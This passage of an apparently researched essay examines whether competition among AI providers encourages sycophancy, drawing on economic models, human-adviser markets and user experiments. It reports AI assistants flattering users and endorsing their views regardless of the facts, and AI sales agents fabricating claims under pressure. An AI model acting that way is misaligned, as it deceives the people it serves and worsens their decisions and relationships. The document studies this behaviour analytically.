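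By Theorem 3, sycophancy spreads as the company advertises higher precision. Once the advertised precision is high enough, every optimal rule is sycophantic throughout any given range of estimates where the user checks more when more surprised. A step toward the user's view reduces checking in proportion to the step, while the loss from the added error grows with the square of the step, so the reduction in checking outweighs the loss when the step is small enough.

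Complete honesty is never the best rule in this model, whatever the pattern of checking. A provider could therefore stop rewarding agreement in training and still have a reason to flatter. This incentive weakens as the AI's actual precision approaches the advertised level, so the theory predicts that sycophancy will vary by topic.

Cheng and Reshidi's model includes competition only through the company's wish to look reliable, which they attribute to users choosing whichever assistant they believe is best. The model has only one provider, so it can't be used to predict how adding more would change the result. Competition might lead companies to advertise ever higher scores while their assistants remain mediocre on tax or family law, which would eventually increase sycophancy on those topics. Or it might lead companies to improve their assistants until they are as good as advertised.

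The model also makes the strong assumption that the company knows how precise its assistant is in each domain and chooses the rule accordingly. Training on user approval might produce a similar result without this planning. If users check surprising answers, find some errors and click thumbs-down, but never notice errors in the answers they were happy to hear, preference training will favour answers close to what users expect.

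*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) includes direct rivalry. A user with an imperfect idea of the truth compares two chatbots, both of which earn rewards for seeming informed. Only one has the information needed to answer, so the other can only produce something plausible. The paper shows that competition for reputation can keep the informed chatbot truthful, though the uninformed one still makes things up.

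### Can several biased assistants add up to an honest one?

A user might also do well by consulting several assistants whose biases differ. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that this can work even when no single provider shares the user's interests. The providers in their model want to influence what the user does. The condition is that her interests lie in, or close to, the "convex hull" of the providers' interests, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Let u(a, y) be what she gets from action a when the facts are y, and let U_i(a, y) be what provider i gets. There must be weights w_i, none of them negative and together equal to one, and a constant c such that

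|Σ w_i U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y

The paper's example is a doctor who consults AI assistants sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drugs. Because one company's sale is another's loss, the sales motives cancel out when the companies' interests are averaged, leaving only their shared interest in patients' recovery.

This helps the doctor because poor advice can't last when the match is exact. Suppose she is getting poor advice and any provider could switch to telling her all she needs to know. Her gain from the switch would equal a weighted average of the providers' gains, so if she would gain, at least one provider would gain too, and it would switch. When the match is only approximate, she ends up at most 2ε worse off than with a provider that fully shared her interests. The same guarantee holds if she tests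 all the assistants and then uses only the best one.

The providers do have to respond to one another. In a counterexample from the paper, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer advise a judge, and their interests add up exactly to hers. If each ignores the other, the prosecutor's best strategy is to reveal nothing, and the defence lawyer's is to pass off half the guilty defendants as innocent. The judge then scores 5/3 on average, compared with 2 under full information.

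A more serious problem for assistants is that the providers may all lean the same way, toward the user's own view. Suppose the man who quarrelled with his sister thinks there is a 60% chance that he was in the right. He scores 1 if he chooses correctly between apologising and standing firm, and 0 if he doesn't. Two providers value his score as he does, but they also get a bonus when he stands firm, 2 points for one and 3 for the other, because contented users come back.

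Every weighted average of the providers' interests contains a bonus of at least 2, so his interests lie outside the hull. Even when he was in the wrong, the providers get 2 and 3 points if he stands firm and only 1 if he apologises. Both assistants therefore tell him that he was right, whatever the facts. Even if he expects this and discounts it, he learns nothing from them. He stands firm, which is the correct choice 60% of the time, whereas honest advice would have led him to the correct choice every time. Neither provider gains by switching to honest advice, and adding ten more providers with the same kind of bonus would make no difference. A provider that earned 2 points whenever he apologised would restore the guarantee, but it is hard to think of a business that would make money this way.

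The paired-task test described earlier supports this shared-bias objection, since every model leaned toward the user on average. The objection also applies to Collina and colleagues' later theorem about personalised assistants, which relies on a similar condition for each user.

Collina and colleagues suggest another way to meet the condition. If every provider aims at the user's interests and misses at random, independently of the others, the errors average out. With two possible actions and two possible states of the facts, their formula requires 254 providers to guarantee a 95% chance that a simple average comes within 0.1 of the user's interests. Fewer might be enough in practice, but providers that train on similar human ratings are unlikely to miss independently.

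The team also tested the idea on moral judgments, using 100 personas created by rewording one model's instructions. The best weighted average of their judgments had about half the error of the best single persona. But the personas weren't given the user's opinion of each case, so the experiment couldn't detect a bias toward that opinion.

### When reputation favours candour

The providers in the quarrel example care about what the man does and gain nothing by taking customers from each other. If he could tell which assistant was honest, and providers wanted his custom, one of them might win him by being candid. Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, study a market of this kind, in which each user can see which providers make correct predictions for her and picks one of those at random. With two providers, the market share of each is

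½ (share of users it gets right + share of users that only it gets right)

Suppose one provider is right for 80 users in 100. A rival with an identical model would split those users with it, leaving each with 40. If the rival's model is right for only 70 users, but these include the 20 whom the first provider fails, the rival gets 45 users and the first provider gets 55. A rival can therefore gain more users by being right where others are wrong than by being right more often, and in this example all 100 users can find an accurate provider.

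Users of assistants rarely see so clearly who is right. For a flattering answer to cost a provider anything, the user has to discover the error, remember it and hold the assistant responsible, and then actually leave. Call the probabilities of these three steps p, m and s, and let V be the revenue that the provider loses when she goes. If flattery brings in extra revenue g, candour pays when

p · m · s · V > g

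With made-up values of 10%, 50%, 20% and $300, the expected cost of the flattering answer is $3. If she discovered the error 90% of the time instead of 10%, it would be $27. Because the probabilities multiply, a failure at any one step protects the flatterer.

Users are more likely to catch errors when answers are easy to check, as long as they also check the answers they like. A programmer runs all her code, including the code that looks right, but a man who is told that a quarrel was his sister's fault has little reason to investigate further.

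Fast feedback also raises p and makes it easier to trace an error to its source. Gentzkow and Shapiro note that when weather forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. They also examined the football predictions of sports editors at the New York Times from 1994 to 2000 and found no overall favouritism toward the city's two teams, although many readers would presumably have liked it. People can check both kinds of forecast within days, but they may never find out whether advice about a career or a marriage was right.

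In the newspaper model, readers conclude that a paper is ordinary after one proven mistake, but people who use an assistant every day forget many of its errors. Providers also replace their models often, so last year's mistakes may be a poor guide to this year's product. Public records could keep track of errors for users. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested six ways of telling AI agents to be honest while they acted as merchants under pressure to win sales. Only a warning that described a penalty to the merchant's reputation reduced fabrication substantially. It brought the rate down to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while two other models stayed at 81% and 72%. These merchants were selling goods, and the models are now old, but the experiment suggests that a reputational penalty can work where appeals to honesty fail.

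Easy switching raises s. People who already use two assistants can ask the other one more often. Someone whose assistant has stored months of personal details and projects has more to lose by leaving, and may tolerate errors that would have put her off in the first week. An employer can compare assistants for its staff before committing to one. It can give each assistant the same questions with known answers, include some in which the user states a false belief, and choose the provider whose assistant corrects those beliefs.

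## What has competition done to candour among human advisers?

In some markets where people sell their judgments, the number of sellers has changed over time or differs from place to place. Economists have used these differences to estimate how competition affects candour. More competition went with more pleasing verdicts in credit ratings and car inspections, but with less biased forecasts among stock analysts.

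### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA down to D. The company that issues a bond pays for the rating, and investors read it for free. The company wants a high grade because it can then borrow more cheaply, but investors want the rating to be accurate. Rating agencies used to charge investors, but they switched in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying let investors share ratings without paying.

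Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated credit rating until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings*, used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded.

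Moody's and S&P gave firms higher credit ratings where Fitch had gained more market share. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five, or one in nine after adjusting for each firm's finances. Ratings also became worse at predicting default. Firms rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms rated "investment-grade" where Fitch had 13% of the market, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had 31%. The sample contained fewer than 200 defaults, so these ratios are rough.

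Becker and Milbourn think the likeliest explanation is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. Suppose that inflating its ratings in one industry earns an agency an extra $12 million now, with a 20% risk of losing all its future profits there. If those profits are worth $100 million, the expected loss is $20 million and honesty pays. If a new rival cuts them to $50 million, the expected loss is $10 million and inflation pays. (The figures are made up.)

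Fitch wasn't assigned to industries at random, which is the weak point of this evidence. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch had grown faster in booming industries or in those where defaults were especially hard to predict. When they used only the growth predicted by Fitch's 1995 position, the estimated effect on ratings was larger, but so imprecise that they advise against relying on its size. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings*, found no relation between Fitch's share and rating levels after controlling for unobserved differences between industries, which leaves the best-known example of competition corrupting advice in some doubt.

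Evidence from other kinds of rating is mixed too. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers government ratings from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips of insurance companies' ratings, which improved when S&P entered a market that had only one agency. Competition from a second agency may therefore improve ratings even if a third agency makes them worse.

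### Emissions tests and the garage next door

New York requires regular emissions tests and licenses private garages to do them. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more than the test fee.

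Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and adjusted for the car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the area. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, this means a little over 1% of the cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

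The pass rate didn't rise with the number of nearby garages at those that test only their own organisation's vehicles, which have no customers to lose, or for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages. This suggests that the higher pass rates in crowded neighbourhoods aren't simply due to better-maintained cars. The most convincing evidence is that an additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.25 points for cars from 2000 or earlier and hardly at all for newer cars, on which faults were harder to hide. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's computer, but this leaves some of its self-checks incomplete, and the rules allowed two incomplete checks on the older cars but only one on the newer ones.

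There are also direct signs of cheating. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its limits, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed straight away. New York audits every garage at least once a year, and in 2010 it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Local competition still had an effect despite this enforcement.

### Stock analysts after mergers

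Analysts at brokerage houses forecast companies' earnings. Investors want accurate forecasts, but the companies like optimistic ones and may give their banking business to a house whose analyst provides them. The forecasts in the study below were too high by an average of 2.8% of the share price.

*Competition and Bias* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2010) studies brokerage house mergers. If both houses had an analyst covering the same company, the merged house usually kept only one, for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. The study covers 15 mergers between 1980 and 2005 and 948 stocks that both merging houses had followed. It compares each stock with others of similar size, valuation, past returns and number of analysts.

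The affected stocks lost one analyst on average, and the bias in their forecasts rose by 0.13% of the share price, or about a twentieth of its usual level. This estimate is only marginally significant. The rise was nearly as large, and more precisely estimated, among analysts at houses not involved in the merger, so merged houses keeping their more optimistic analyst can't explain it. The rise was much larger where few analysts had covered the stock. It was 0.78% of the share price where five or fewer had, 0.17% where six to twenty had, and negligible where more had.

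Competition may help here because a company has to win over every analyst to keep bad news quiet, and the more analysts there are, the more likely one is to refuse. Hong and Kacperczyk give the example of Meredith Whitney, then a little-known analyst at a smaller house, who warned in October 2007 that Citibank might go bankrupt. Other analysts then had to report the same bad news, and Whitney became famous. An analyst can therefore do very well by reporting bad news when all the others are silent.

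Two differences may explain why competition would improve analysts' forecasts but worsen credit ratings. Becker and Milbourn point out that analysts are paid indirectly by the investors who use their work, while rating agencies are paid by the companies they judge. Analysts also get feedback sooner, because companies publish their earnings every year, while a bond may not mature for ten or twenty years after an agency first rates it.

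### Advisers and newspapers

An adviser paid by the person who uses the advice can still mislead that person. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained actors with various investment portfolios to financial advisers. The advisers supported or opposed a client's strategy depending on which earned them more. They tended to encourage mistakes that were profitable for them, such as chasing whatever had gone up recently, but when a client arrived with a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio, they pushed funds with higher fees.

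The study didn't vary the number of competitors, so it can't show that competition caused this. Schoar has suggested that competition could make things worse if many clients know little about finance, because honest advisers may lose them to others who make exaggerated claims.

Newspaper readers are more like users who enjoy agreement. In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro measured how often American daily newspapers used phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats in Congress, such as "death tax" or "estate tax". Readers preferred papers that shared their politics, and their preferences accounted for about 20% of the variation in slant. Ownership explained far less. Most American cities have only one daily paper, so a newspaper can cater to its readers even without a local rival.

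Competition can nevertheless change whom a newspaper tries to please. Hong and Kacperczyk cite research by Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin on the nineteenth century, when political parties funded many American papers and expected support in return. Cheap newsprint then increased competition and made objective reporting more profitable, so papers gained by catering less to their political sponsors and more to their readers.

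### An adviser paid to match the boss's opinion

Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) explains how an employee can come to tell a manager what the manager already thinks, even if the manager hates flattery. The manager wants to reward careful research but can't yet check the facts, so the manager compares the employee's report with his or her own impression. The employee therefore gains by guessing that impression and matching the report to it.

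A simplified version shows how large the distortion can be. An employee researches how many units a product will sell and arrives at an estimate w. The manager has a separate estimate m, and the employee has picked up a hint h about what it is. The employee's pay depends on how close the report comes to m. Say that the errors in w, m and h are independent, with variances σ_w², σ_m² and σ_h², and that nobody has any other information. An honest report and the best-paid report are both weighted averages of w and h, but they give the hint different weights:

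honest weight on h = σ_w² / (σ_w² + σ_m² + σ_h²)

best-paid weight on h = (σ_w² + σ_m²) / (σ_w² + σ_m² + σ_h²)

Even an honest employee gives some weight to the hint, because the manager may know something useful. If the three variances are equal, an honest employee gives the hint a weight of one third, but the weight that pays most is two thirds. With research pointing to 100 units and a hint of 160, the honest report is 120 and the best-paid one is 140. If the manager announces the figure of 160 beforehand, σ_h² is zero, so the best-paid report is 160 and the manager learns nothing from the research they paid for.

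In Prendergast's model, a fixed salary would remove an employee's reason to conform but also the reason to do any research, so the firm has to balance discouraging conformity against encouraging research. Competition between employees wouldn't solve the problem by itself, since a second employee on the same terms would also aim for 160.

Someone who rates an assistant's answer before checking it is in the manager's position. Often they have also stated their own opinion in the question, much as the manager announces a figure.

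### Who pays, who loses and whether the truth comes out

| Adviser | Who pays | Who bears the cost of a false answer | Does the truth come out later? | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating agency | The company being rated | Investors | Yes if the company defaults, often after years | Higher and less informative ratings in one study, no change in rating levels in another |
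| Emissions tester | The car's owner | People who breathe the exhaust | Rarely, unless a regulator investigates | More cars pass |
| Stock analyst | Investors, indirectly, though the companies covered also bring in business | Investors | Yes, usually within a year or so | Less optimistic forecasts |
| Financial adviser | The client, through fees | The client | Slowly, and hard to tell apart from luck | Not measured |
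| Newspaper | Readers and advertisers | Readers and other voters | Sometimes | Not measured in the 2010 study, which found that slant follows readers |
| Employee reporting to a manager | The employer | The employer | Too late to affect pay | Not part of the model |

A simple reading of the table is that competition helps whoever can take their business elsewhere. Car owners can choose another garage, and they want their cars to pass. Investors can listen to another analyst, and they want accurate earnings forecasts. In both markets, competition moved the answers toward what these people wanted, so it increased candour only where they wanted accuracy.

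The evidence can't prove this rule, because the markets differ in several ways at once. Analysts have better-placed customers and get faster feedback than rating agencies, and two markets aren't enough to tell which difference matters more. The insurance ratings suggest that the number of competitors at the start also matters.

### Four uses of an assistant

| Use | Who pays | Who bears the cost of a false answer | Does the truth come out later? | Closest human case |
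|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging code | The user or an employer | The same people, and sometimes their customers | Usually within minutes, though security flaws can stay hidden | Stock analyst, with faster feedback |
| Tax question | The user | The user, or other taxpayers if she pays too little | Perhaps years later, if the tax authority checks | Financial adviser or emissions tester |
| Feedback on a novel | The user | The user, in wasted time and rejections | Partly, since rejections seldom come with reasons | Employee reporting to a manager |
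| Quarrel with a partner | The user | The user and the partner | Seldom | Newspaper read by one side |

Debugging is the most favourable case for candour, because the customer wants working code and soon finds out whether she has it.

If an assistant misses a tax deduction, the user overpays and may never know. If it wrongly allows one and nobody checks, she keeps the money and other taxpayers make up the difference, much as a driver benefits from a lenient test. She may come to prefer an assistant that reads the rules more generously. An audit would change her mind, but most people don't expect to be audited.

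A novelist who pays for feedback is also the one who suffers if it is bad, which ought to favour candour. But like Prendergast's manager, she has little except her own opinion to judge the feedback by. If thirty literary agents later turn the book down, she still won't know whether the slow opening chapter she refused to cut was the reason.

The quarrel with the partner combines the worst features of the human cases. The partner is also harmed by bad advice but isn't the customer and can't switch providers on the user's behalf. As in the earlier quarrel between brother and sister, the user never sees what would have happened if the assistant had disagreed.

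### Where the comparison breaks down

Issuers and car owners want a favourable verdict mainly to show to someone else. A driver with a faulty engine can use a false pass without believing it. Someone who asks an assistant about a novel or a quarrel is usually the only audience for the answer, so a false one benefits her only while she believes it. She may enjoy praise, but she also has a reason to want it to be true, which gives candour a better chance than it has in a garage. The exception is when she wants a document for others, such as a letter arguing that her tax deduction is legal, because she can use it without believing it.

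Privacy weakens the competitive pressure to be candid. Ratings and earnings forecasts are public, so investors could compare what each analyst had said, and Whitney's warning forced the others to respond. If an AI assistant tells a man in a private conversation that he treated his partner badly, the assistants flattering other users are under no pressure to change. Published tests of sycophancy can expose a general tendency, but they can't correct the advice those users got.

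Human advisers also tend to sell one kind of judgment, while an assistant provides many under a single subscription. A garage that fails a car at inspection may lose the customer entirely, but a programmer who relies on an assistant for code may put up with its criticism of her novel.

Finally, a mechanic can decide car by car whether to be lenient, whereas a provider trains one model for all its users' questions. The provider can try to make the model strict about code and gentle about relationships, but habits learned on one kind of question may carry over to another. Training that rewards working code could make the model more willing to correct people in general, and training on ratings of personal advice could make it less willing. No garage or rating agency faces quite this problem, so evidence from human advisers gives little guidance on which effect would be stronger.

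## Which assistant do people choose after trying both kinds?

Competition moved human advisers toward what their customers wanted, so its effect on AI assistants depends partly on what users want. When researchers gave people agreeable and critical assistants to use, a small majority chose the agreeable one for advice about their personal lives. But making an ordinary assistant even more agreeable didn't make it more popular.

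### What people say they want

Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale that asked people in general terms what they want from AI. Respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value.

People also say that they would rather get comfort from friends. In one of the five experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 228 Americans described a personal problem and rated how much different kinds of support would matter to them. Some rated support from an AI and others rated support from someone close to them. Emotional support mattered more from a friend or relative by 0.77 standard deviations, and validation by 0.64. Practical advice mattered about equally from both. (A standard deviation measures how much individual ratings vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and one of 0.8 is large.)

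In another of the experiments, 391 people discussed a personal problem with a version of GPT-4o that either agreed with them or stayed neutral. They rated the agreeing version about the same for practical advice, but 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for validation, both of which people had said mattered less coming from an AI.

### Agreement about personal problems

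The best-known evidence that people prefer agreement comes from three experiments with 2,405 Americans. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports all three. Two used four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each dispute, forum readers had found the person asking to be in the wrong. Participants imagined being that person and read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-turn chat with an endorsing or a disapproving assistant.

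People preferred the endorsing replies in all three experiments. On seven-point scales, they rated the quality of these replies 0.46 to 0.90 points higher and their likelihood of returning with similar questions 0.61 to 0.96 points higher. In the live chats, endorsement also led people to rate their own behaviour in the conflict about 25% higher on a scale from wrong to right, and made them about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

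Participants seem to have liked the agreement itself, rather than a warm tone. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues presented the replies in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Style had no significant effect on how participants rated the replies' quality or on whether they intended to return.

The experiments probably overstate how many users a provider would lose by being candid, because they compared an endorsing assistant with a disapproving one. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the alternative model in the imagined disputes as critical but polite. Criticism was reasonable in those disputes, since forum readers had already judged the person to be in the wrong. But some of the people in the live chats had presumably behaved well, and a candid assistant would have told them so. Cheng and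 colleagues did not test a neutral assistant, and note that people often took neutral replies as approval. The endorsing assistant in the live chats approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so users were choosing roughly between an ordinary assistant and one that took the other side.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes an experiment that is closer to a consumer's choice, because each participant tried all the options. Five hundred Americans briefly discussed a personal situation with each of three versions of GPT-4o, labelled only A, B and C. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Asked which version they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeing one. Those participants tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the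 others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging version more often called its advice the most objective.

This majority is narrow, and with 500 people the true share could be anywhere from about 50% to 59%. The reported test statistic implies that the other two versions got 125 and 102 votes, so only either a fifth or a quarter of the participants, not the full remaining 45.4%, chose to be challenged. In the earlier model, a minority gets its own product from n competing providers only if it accounts for more than 1/n of revenue, so a segment of that size would need about five providers instead of three.

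The appeal of agreement didn't wear off quickly either. The longest experiment in the same paper split 1,364 people among the three versions and a group with no AI. Those with an assistant discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. Many of the topics involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. People with the agreeing version consistently felt more understood and found the chats more helpful than people with the other two. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the assistant kept no memory of earlier chats.

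By the end, people with the agreeing version were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). If this reflects a lasting change, an agreeable assistant could gain users partly by making their interactions with other people seem less satisfying.

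### Adding more agreement to an ordinary assistant

The experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested the opposite change, making an ordinary assistant more sycophantic. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in a fund, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or what they thought somebody's tax bill would be. They first said which way they were leaning. Before some decisions they chatted for a few minutes with an assistant designed to resemble ChatGPT, and before others with a version that had an extra instruction to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". They made the rest without any chat.

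The ordinary assistant was already sycophantic: 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. The extra instruction increased this to 77%. The instruction also lowered usefulness ratings by 0.07 points and enjoyment ratings by 0.03, both on five-point scales. These drops match the small fall mentioned earlier in the share of people who wanted the same chatbot again. One of these choices took effect for 1% of participants, so participants had some reason to choose carefully.

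These effects are tiny, but the experiment included about 10,000 conversations, enough to rule out a strong preference for extra agreement. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of extra agreement on choosing the same chatbot again runs from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of 0.1. One likely reason people did not prefer the more sycophantic version is that it mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often in tasks that had one.

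Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary version, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one, and the accuracy-first version described earlier, which they call "objective". Average satisfaction was 4.41 out of 5 with the ordinary version and 3.76 with the objective one, which people also trusted less. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly differently from the ordinary one.

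In the accuracy test with repeated challenges, the strongly sycophantic version ended up with the right answer only 8.7% of the time, far less often than the ordinary version. People discussing a four-day week had little chance to notice this weakness, and their ratings didn't reflect it.

Each version had only about 50 participants, so the margin of error was roughly a quarter of a point. The study could easily have missed effects as small as those in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, in either direction. Its objective version was also told to skip unnecessary praise and be brief. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the way the assistant expressed it. But people exchanged about the same number of messages with every version, so disagreement didn't make them end the conversation sooner.

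### When users discount flattery

People may put up with some sycophancy because the advice still helps them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compares the final choices of people who had been leaning opposite ways. The gap between the two groups was about a fifth smaller after a chat with the ordinary assistant than without a chat. It should have widened if sycophancy had simply confirmed what people thought, and 82% of the 249 researchers who predicted the result expected it to widen. Participants also made smaller errors on tasks with a correct answer. With the more sycophantic version, the gap was about the same as without a chat.

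The paper offers an explanation in which users know that assistants lean their way and allow for it. A simplified version shows how this works. Say that the evidence points to a figure e, the assistant adds a slant s in the direction the user hopes for, and the user expects a slant of ŝ. The user then concludes that the true figure is

e + s − ŝ

Suppose the evidence suggests that the coffee van will sell 60 cups a day. The assistant forecasts 90, but the owner knows that it usually adds 30, so she correctly infers 60. If an update raises the assistant's forecast to 120 and she doesn't notice the change, she infers 90. Only the unexpected part of the slant misleads her. This fits the findings that people's choices converged more with the ordinary assistant than with the extra-sycophantic one, and more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less. But regular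 users may also be better at getting useful information out of an assistant.

If users discount in this way, they may also discount a candid assistant's answers. When the owner switches to an assistant that honestly predicts 60 cups, she may still subtract 30 and be too pessimistic about her sales until she learns to trust it. A provider therefore gains little from being candid unless it can also convince users that it is.

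Discounting also works only if the assistant's answer depends on the facts. It didn't in the earlier example of the man who quarrelled with his sister. People may find it easier to correct an optimistic sales figure than to work out how much of an assistant's sympathy they deserved.

### A preferred level of agreement

| Experiment | Topic | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Which people preferred |
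|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | A real past conflict | Disapproved of the user's actions | Endorsed them about as often as commercial models | More agreeable |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, choice of three | A personal situation | Neutral or challenging | Told to agree | More agreeable, by a narrow majority |
| Naveed and Fain, below the default | Policy questions | Objective | Ordinary | More agreeable |
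| Naveed and Fain, above the default | Policy questions | Ordinary | Mildly or strongly sycophantic | No detectable difference |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Mostly economic decisions | Ordinary | Told to build confidence in the user's leaning | Less agreeable, by a little |

These results are compatible if people like more agreement up to a point and then stop caring or start to dislike it. That point would be near the default of today's assistants. Participants clearly preferred something like the default to a more critical assistant, but making the assistant more agreeable than the default increased their preference for it little or not at all.

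Naveed and Fain's figures allow a rough test of this idea. They measured how often each version agreed with a user's stated view on questions about language research, where a neutral assistant would agree about 50% of the time. The objective version agreed 54.8% of the time, the ordinary one 71.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 89.5%. Compared with the ordinary version, satisfaction was 0.64 points lower with the objective version and about 0.12 points lower with the strongly sycophantic one, though the second difference could easily be chance. A parabola through these three points peaks at about 78% agreement, only six percentage points above the ordinary version, and satisfaction there would be just 0.05 points higher. A parabola can be drawn through almost any three points, so this doesn't prove that a peak exists, but if there is one, it is probably close to the ordinary version's level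 of agreement.

The results for economic decisions are less conclusive, because that experiment didn't test an assistant less sycophantic than the ordinary one. Participants slightly disliked extra sycophancy, which could mean that the ordinary assistant suited them or that it was already too sycophantic. People might therefore choose a candid assistant for tasks like these.

The preferred level of agreeableness probably depends on the topic. Someone estimating a tax bill wants information, and an assistant that mostly supports her first guess provides less of it. Someone describing a family quarrel may want to feel understood, which an assistant can provide immediately by agreeing. Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* were more interested in talking to the AI about tasks with a correct answer and less interested in talking to it about moral ones. An assistant trained to be equally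 agreeable on every topic would therefore be too agreeable for some questions or too critical for others.

Average preferences can also hide divisions among users. If half want more agreement than the default and half want less, changing the default in either direction pleases one half and annoys the other, so average ratings barely move. The choice among three versions can't show whether users are divided this way, because each person chose only once.

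Familiarity could also produce a peak at the default. Most participants had probably used ChatGPT or something similar, and may have marked down anything that behaved differently. In that case, users would prefer whatever level providers offered. If providers gradually made their assistants more candid, users might come to like candour more.

A peak near the default means a provider can't win many users by flattering them more than its rivals do, so competition is less likely to make assistants ever more agreeable. A provider could lose users by becoming much more critical, but a slight move toward candour should lose it few, because a smooth curve is nearly flat around its peak.

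### Disagreeing in the user's own terms

An adviser may be able to disagree with people without putting them off if it appeals to things they care about. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested this with 121 people in the US and UK. Participants filled in a questionnaire that measured their values, such as how much they cared about achievement compared with looking after others. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers, and said which adviser they would want to ask.

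One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a presentation at work. For somebody who cared more about other people than about achievement, the replies were along these lines:

- go, because being there shows that you care about her
- go, because turning up is good for your reputation
- stay home, because you will be a better friend if you don't overstretch yourself

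The third kind of adviser, which argued from the person's values but recommended the option they didn't favour, received 40% of the choices. The adviser that matched both the person's values and their favoured option received 31%, and the one that matched only the option received 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative if the argument for it appeals to something they care about. The coffee-van owner might accept "keep your job for now" more readily from an assistant that reminded her how much she wanted to be independent.

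The result may have a less encouraging explanation. Two of the advisers always recommended the same option, so they split the people who agreed with it. Suppose that participants picked an adviser who recommended what they would have done anyway, and that the questionnaire predicted this correctly 60% of the time. The two advisers that recommended the expected option would get 30% each, and the third would get 40%. These shares are almost identical to the actual ones. The advisers' replies depended on the questionnaire, and participants hadn't told them what they wanted to do, so people who chose the third adviser may not have felt that it was disagreeing with them.

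The preference also weakened when people chose an adviser for new tasks without seeing what it would say. The third adviser no longer led the one that matched on everything, and no adviser was clearly ahead. The share of participants who rejected all three ranged from 12% when they only wanted advice to 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf.

It is also unclear whether agreement makes criticism more persuasive. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, opposing arguments had no more influence in chats where the assistant had also raised more supporting ones. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't support the idea that an assistant has to flatter people before they will listen.

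### Whether knowing about flattery changes the choice

If people choose agreeable assistants only because they don't notice the flattery, pointing it out should help candid rivals. People do notice large differences when researchers ask them to look. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than mildly sycophantic ones. In ordinary use, people may not be looking, and *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Noshin and colleagues suggesting that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy as it happens. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the endorsing assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

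In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning would make a difference. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. For a third group, the banner added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A fourth group also read that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

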